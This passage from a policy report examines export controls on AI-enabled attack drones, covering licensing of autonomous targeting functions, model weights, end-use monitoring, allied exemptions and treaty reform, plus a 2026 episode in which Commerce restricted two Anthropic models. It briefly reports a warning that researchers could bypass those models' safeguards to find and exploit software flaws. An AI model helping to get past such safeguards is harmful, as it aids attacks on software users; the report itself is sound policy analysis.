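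Anduril's complaint that licensing is too slow for software makes this more urgent. If the State Department granted blanket approval for software updates for allied countries, an ally could get protection against new Russian jamming within days, but it could also get new autonomous functions just as quickly without any official reviewing them.

A better rule would sort updates by what they change. The Commerce Department already does this for some civilian software, through a license exception that covers error corrections but not new capabilities. The State Department could give standing approval for fixes to navigation, radio links and resistance to jamming, and require a new license for any update that reduces the operator's role in choosing or attacking targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 treats updates to American weapons in much the same way, so officials have a definition to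 start from.

The rule would also have to cover disabled functions. If an HX-2 ships with disabled code that can make the attack decision, the buyer may only need to change a setting to enable it. License applications should therefore list every targeting function in the delivered software, including disabled ones.

Manufacturers can make unauthorized changes harder by building drones that run only software the company has digitally signed. A buyer could still replace the onboard computer and write its own code. That would take skilled engineers and months of testing, which many armies can't spare, but it would be well within the abilities of Turkey or the UAE's arms group, EDGE.

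### Model weights and training data

A drone recognizes a tank using model weights, which are numbers the software learns from labeled images. ITAR's definitions of software and technical data are older than modern machine learning, but they are presumably broad enough to cover the weights of a model made for a weapon. Training images are a harder case because a photograph of a destroyer is not controlled, and publicly available information generally falls outside export rules.

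*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It also reports that Ukraine runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia's cheap Jetson Orin computers.

American controls on AI have mostly concerned models much larger than those used in small drones. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time. The rule applied to unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. One Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second and would need more than 3,000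 years to reach that total. No plausible targeting model for a small drone would take nearly that much computation to train.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same measure also added a new license requirement for exporters who know that a data center will use advanced chips to remotely provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

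The new limit equals about 760 H200s. A Chinese company that wanted to train a drone's vision model could rent a few of these chips and stay far below the limit.

Governments could control weights and labeled datasets according to the task they serve. The Commerce Department took this approach in January 2020, when it placed a temporary control on software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The control defined the software by its function and set no threshold for computing power. A similar entry for targeting models would cover very large systems and those small enough to run on an Nvidia Jetson. It would do little about models that people train on public photographs and publish online.

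### The license requirement on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government required export licenses for two named AI models. This was separate from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and involved a different department.

On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone.

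Commerce often uses such letters for chips. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, by a former State Department legal adviser (Egan, 2026), describes this one as unprecedented. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a hosted model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. Under the rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers. The essay points out that engineers can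 also reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown questions that authority, citing three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. It adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the power that the letter assumed it already had.

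The license requirement lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rules on Mythos. On June 30, it told the company that neither model needed a license anymore, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, but appears not to have done so as of early December. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter, and the withdrawal may have made the case moot.

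The case proves that a government can restrict a particular model within hours. It is less useful as a precedent for weapons, because the order worked only because Anthropic controlled its own servers. Once an HX-2 with its model on board has reached a Ukrainian unit, a government cannot take the model back by sending Helsing a letter. The US government also has much clearer legal authority over military software such as Anduril's Lattice. The precedent matters most for general-purpose models, which are not on the Munitions List, when foreign armies use them for planning or intelligence.

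The shutdown also did harm that regulators of military AI should expect to see again. It hurt people who defend networks against hackers, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors, according to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames this on the lack of a standard process for evaluating models and the lack of milder remedies when someone finds a problem.

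Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare the episode to America's control of GPS. The possibility that the United States could deny others the signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. A Polish general who saw Fable become unavailable would have good reason to ask who can disable a Barracuda.

### Factories in the buyer's country

The MTCR's ban on exporting factories doesn't cover Category II systems, so Anduril can help Poland make Barracuda-500Ms without breaking the regime's rules, and the same would be true in the UAE. ITAR's sales territories and reexport rules limit what these plants may sell, but only while the product depends on American parts or data.

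The UAE shows how little the regime can do about a new producer outside it. In 2018, an Emirati representative told the Congressional Research Service that the country needed no policy on exporting Category I drones because it neither made nor exported them, but press and expert reports name it as an exporter.

Buyers of Category I systems promise not to pass on the systems or any "replicas" or "derivatives" of them. Exporting governments could demand the same promise whenever they license the production of an AI-enabled weapon, whatever its size. Only the two governments involved would need to agree. Inspectors could compare a suspicious new airframe with the licensed one, but they would struggle to prove that an engineer had reused what she learned about software. The promise would therefore work best if the buyer still needed something from the exporter, such as updates or a component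 that is hard to make.

### Civilian parts and software

Listing the Barracuda's many civilian components as weapons parts would be impractical. The Jetson computers that guide Ukrainian drones also run warehouse robots and university experiments, and a rule covering every sale would overwhelm officials with license applications.

Controls on use are more practical than controls on parts. Under EU law, a company must apply for a license to export unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities have told it that the buyer may use the technology for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Governments could write a similar rule for parts, software and datasets that a buyer may put into autonomous weapons, and apply it only to exports to embargoed countries and to forces with a record of attacking civilians.

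This option would be the cheapest for startups and their suppliers, because a small company with no compliance staff would have little to do until a letter arrived. Commerce published no criteria for its letter to Anthropic, which illustrates the danger of this approach. A rule for weapons parts would need published criteria, a deadline for the government's decision and a way to appeal.

China makes many of the motors, cameras and batteries that small drones use, so a buyer refused by Western suppliers would probably get similar parts from Shenzhen. A Western rule would hinder a buyer more if it needed a particular American chip or well-supported software, though even that buyer could turn to smugglers.

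### Weapons that buyers use by the thousand

Enhanced end-use monitoring, which tracks weapons by serial number, is difficult even for expensive missiles. The United States sent Ukraine $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment, nearly 40,000 items including attack drones. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that records were overdue for about $1 billion of it. Officials can't tell from an overdue record whether a weapon was stolen.

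Random sampling would reduce the work of inspection and can catch a large diversion, though it would often miss a small theft. Taiwan's second Altius package includes 1,554 attack drones. If 5 percent of them, or about 78, were missing, an inspector who asked to see 60 drones chosen at random by serial number would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the chance would be a little under half.

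Counting the drones in storage works badly once a war begins, because a missing drone may have exploded in combat. Ground stations could record each launch, so inspectors could check that stored drones plus recorded launches equal the number delivered. Manufacturers could also make drones that need a new digital key every few months, so that a stolen Anduril Altius would stop working when its key expired.

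Buyers would have reason to refuse such keys. Taiwan might be unable to renew them during a Chinese blockade, and no army wants a foreign company to be able to disable its weapons in wartime. The United States wouldn't accept this for its own forces, as President Trump's June 2026 memorandum shows. Launch records are easier to accept because they leave the weapon working.

### Who would have to agree, and who could check

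The proposals below would change who needs a license, what counts as a weapon or what a buyer must promise.

| Proposal | Who must agree | How to check compliance | Cost to small firms | What outside suppliers might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation's exemptions for allies | Congress and each participating ally | Review allies' laws, security clearances and cyber defenses | Lower than now, because fewer sales need licenses | Compete with faster Western deliveries |
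| Gupta and Reddie's definition and tests | US agencies at first | Test the software on military tasks | High unless the government pays | Sell models that nobody has tested |
| Licenses for autonomous functions | One government can start | Declarations, code reviews and tests without a radio link | Moderate | Offer the same functions with fewer conditions |
| Human-control terms in sales | The exporting government and the buyer | Mission records and inspections | Low, apart from recording equipment | Offer drones without the terms |

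### The Heritage Foundation's trusted allies

Embree and Fein, writing for the Heritage Foundation, want Congress to give more countries the license exemptions that Australia and Britain now have. Their plan has three tiers, modeled on security clearance levels. The US government would assign each ally to a tier based on its export laws, handling of secrets, contribution to the American arms industry, strength of alliance, cyber defenses and military spending. It would review members regularly and could expel them.

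Australia and Britain's exemption from US export licensing automatically excludes almost everything the MTCR covers, which probably includes the Barracuda-500 and, going by Anduril's range figure, the Altius 600M. Heritage's plan would also end this automatic exclusion. Anduril could then work on missiles with British and Australian engineers with far less paperwork, and small suppliers that can't afford export lawyers would benefit even more.

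Heritage is right that licensing every exchange with Britain wastes time. Its case against the MTCR is weaker. It argues that the regime has failed because China, Iran and Russia have spread missiles and drones anyway. But Iran and China never joined, and their conduct is little evidence of how many more missiles the 35 partners would have sold without the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the regime's standards are widely regarded as effective.

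None of the six criteria covers how an ally uses its weapons. Requiring allies to copy American export law would give some protection against resale, but not against a member that bombs civilians itself. Members could also exchange unreviewed updates that add autonomy.

Heritage would disqualify countries for several kinds of dependence on US adversaries, including Huawei equipment in their telephone networks. This would probably exclude the UAE, where Anduril plans to build its Omen drone. It could also exclude Germany, which has not finished removing Huawei equipment. A government that wanted a large alliance would have to make exceptions, and companies would lobby over them.

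### Gupta and Reddie's definition

Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington changes its AI export rules so often because it never settled what the rules were supposed to prevent. They would define AI weaponization by either intent or capability. A system would qualify if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either much easier. It would also qualify if it could do these things immediately, whatever its developer intended.

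The word "immediately" protects ordinary research. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to find military vehicles, but it would if a few easy changes were enough.

The researchers would measure capability with regular tests. For target recognition, testers might degrade the images or simulate jamming and then record how many real targets the software finds and how many of its detections are wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, would design the tests, and developers would submit their systems to a secure government facility. If a small model on cheap hardware performed a dangerous task well, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds.

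This approach would cover the software that matters in a small drone, which limits on computing power miss. It would be less useful for regulating human control. An HX-2 that follows a vehicle its operator has marked and one that picks its own vehicle could use the same recognition model, get the same score, and both count as weaponized. A government that wanted to distinguish them would need to test the whole weapon, including what it does when nobody approves an attack.

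Test scores may also be misleading. The HX-2 did much better in an exercise in Lithuania than at the front in Ukraine. Laboratory scores could differ even more from battlefield results, and developers would learn to tune their software to the tests. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge this danger and warn that a central testing facility could favor companies with better access to it.

One proposal criticizes current export rules for burdening small laboratories, but it could do the same. It would require anyone exporting an advanced capability to demonstrate that the capability didn't materially increase risk. Anduril could assign a team to that, but a startup with 20 employees and one drone might run out of money while waiting for a test date, unless the government paid for testing and set deadlines.

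### Licensing autonomous functions

A more direct reform would add an entry to control lists for weapons and software that can select and attack targets without further human action. Officials would review this function separately and could approve it for some buyers but not others, without having to prove that the software was advanced or dangerous.

The wording would cause disputes because it would cover Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, and perhaps some homing torpedoes and naval mines. Officials could exempt systems that only shoot down incoming missiles and drones, as the Pentagon's directive does in its review rules. Exempting every older weapon would be harder to justify, because a radar-hunting drone raises much the same questions whether or not it uses machine learning.

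Inspectors could test a drone by cutting its radio link near a vehicle that no operator had marked as a target. If the drone attacked, it would need the special license. If it didn't, a hidden setting might still make it attack, so inspectors would also have to review the code and rely on the company's declaration, with penalties for a false one. Licensing offices have few people who can do this work, so the new entry would slow exports unless governments hired more.

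Manufacturers in countries without the entry would have an advantage. Some buyers might choose a Chinese or Turkish drone for that reason. Others want Western weapons for their quality, or for the alliance that comes with them, and would accept a longer review.

### Conditions on human control

Governments could also leave the control lists unchanged and attach conditions to individual sales. A buyer might promise that a person will approve each target, or that it won't enable autonomous attacks until its own lawyers and engineers have reviewed them. American law already limits the purposes for which buyers may use American weapons, so a condition on how they use them would extend existing practice.

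An exporting government could impose the condition now, on its own. Germany would be a natural candidate because the condition would match Helsing's stated practice for the HX-2 and place little burden on the company. The United States is less likely to go first, since its diplomats helped remove a requirement for human review of AI-selected targets from the United Nations text.

A drone could record when its operator marked a target and when the drone attacked, and the buyer could share these records with the exporting government. But a drone that explodes destroys its own memory, and its link to the ground station may fail before the attack. The records would be least complete under heavy jamming, when an army has the strongest reason to let its drones act alone.

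A buyer at war may also break its promise. Germany would then have to either ignore the breach or cut off a country it wants to defend. A condition that allowed autonomous attacks only in areas without civilians would be easier to keep than a total ban, and Germany would be more willing to enforce it.

### Changing the MTCR, Wassenaar and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Missile Technology Control Regime is poorly suited to regulating autonomy because a nuclear missile is just as dangerous when a person selects its target. Its partners also make decisions by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, can block changes. China agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines without joining, but it has reportedly exported Category I drones, so commitments from non-members may be unreliable.

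Wassenaar suits military AI better because it already covers conventional arms, software and technology. Russia could block a new entry, but the other members can act without it. In September 2024 the United States put national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and eased exports to countries that adopted equivalent rules. Several allies had already done so, and the EU added similar items to its common list in 2025. Germany, Britain and others could agree on an entry for autonomous targeting in the same way. Turkey belongs to Wassenaar and might be persuaded to join them. China and Israel are not members, although Israel uses the Wassenaar lists in its own law.

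The Arms Trade Treaty may need no amendment. Officials can reasonably use the risk assessment it already requires to ask whether the weapon's software can distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the buyer's troops know how to supervise it. The treaty also encourages governments to reassess a license when they learn something new, which would surely include an update that lets a drone choose its own targets.

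Members could adopt these questions as voluntary guidance. EU governments could add them to the user's guide that their licensing officials consult when they apply the Common Position's eight criteria. Amending the treaty would be slower, but Russia couldn't block an amendment because it never joined, and members can adopt one by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus. The amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it.

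Germany and Britain are parties to the treaty, so new guidance could affect how they license exports by Helsing and BAE Systems. It would not apply to Anduril's sales from the United States, which never ratified the treaty.
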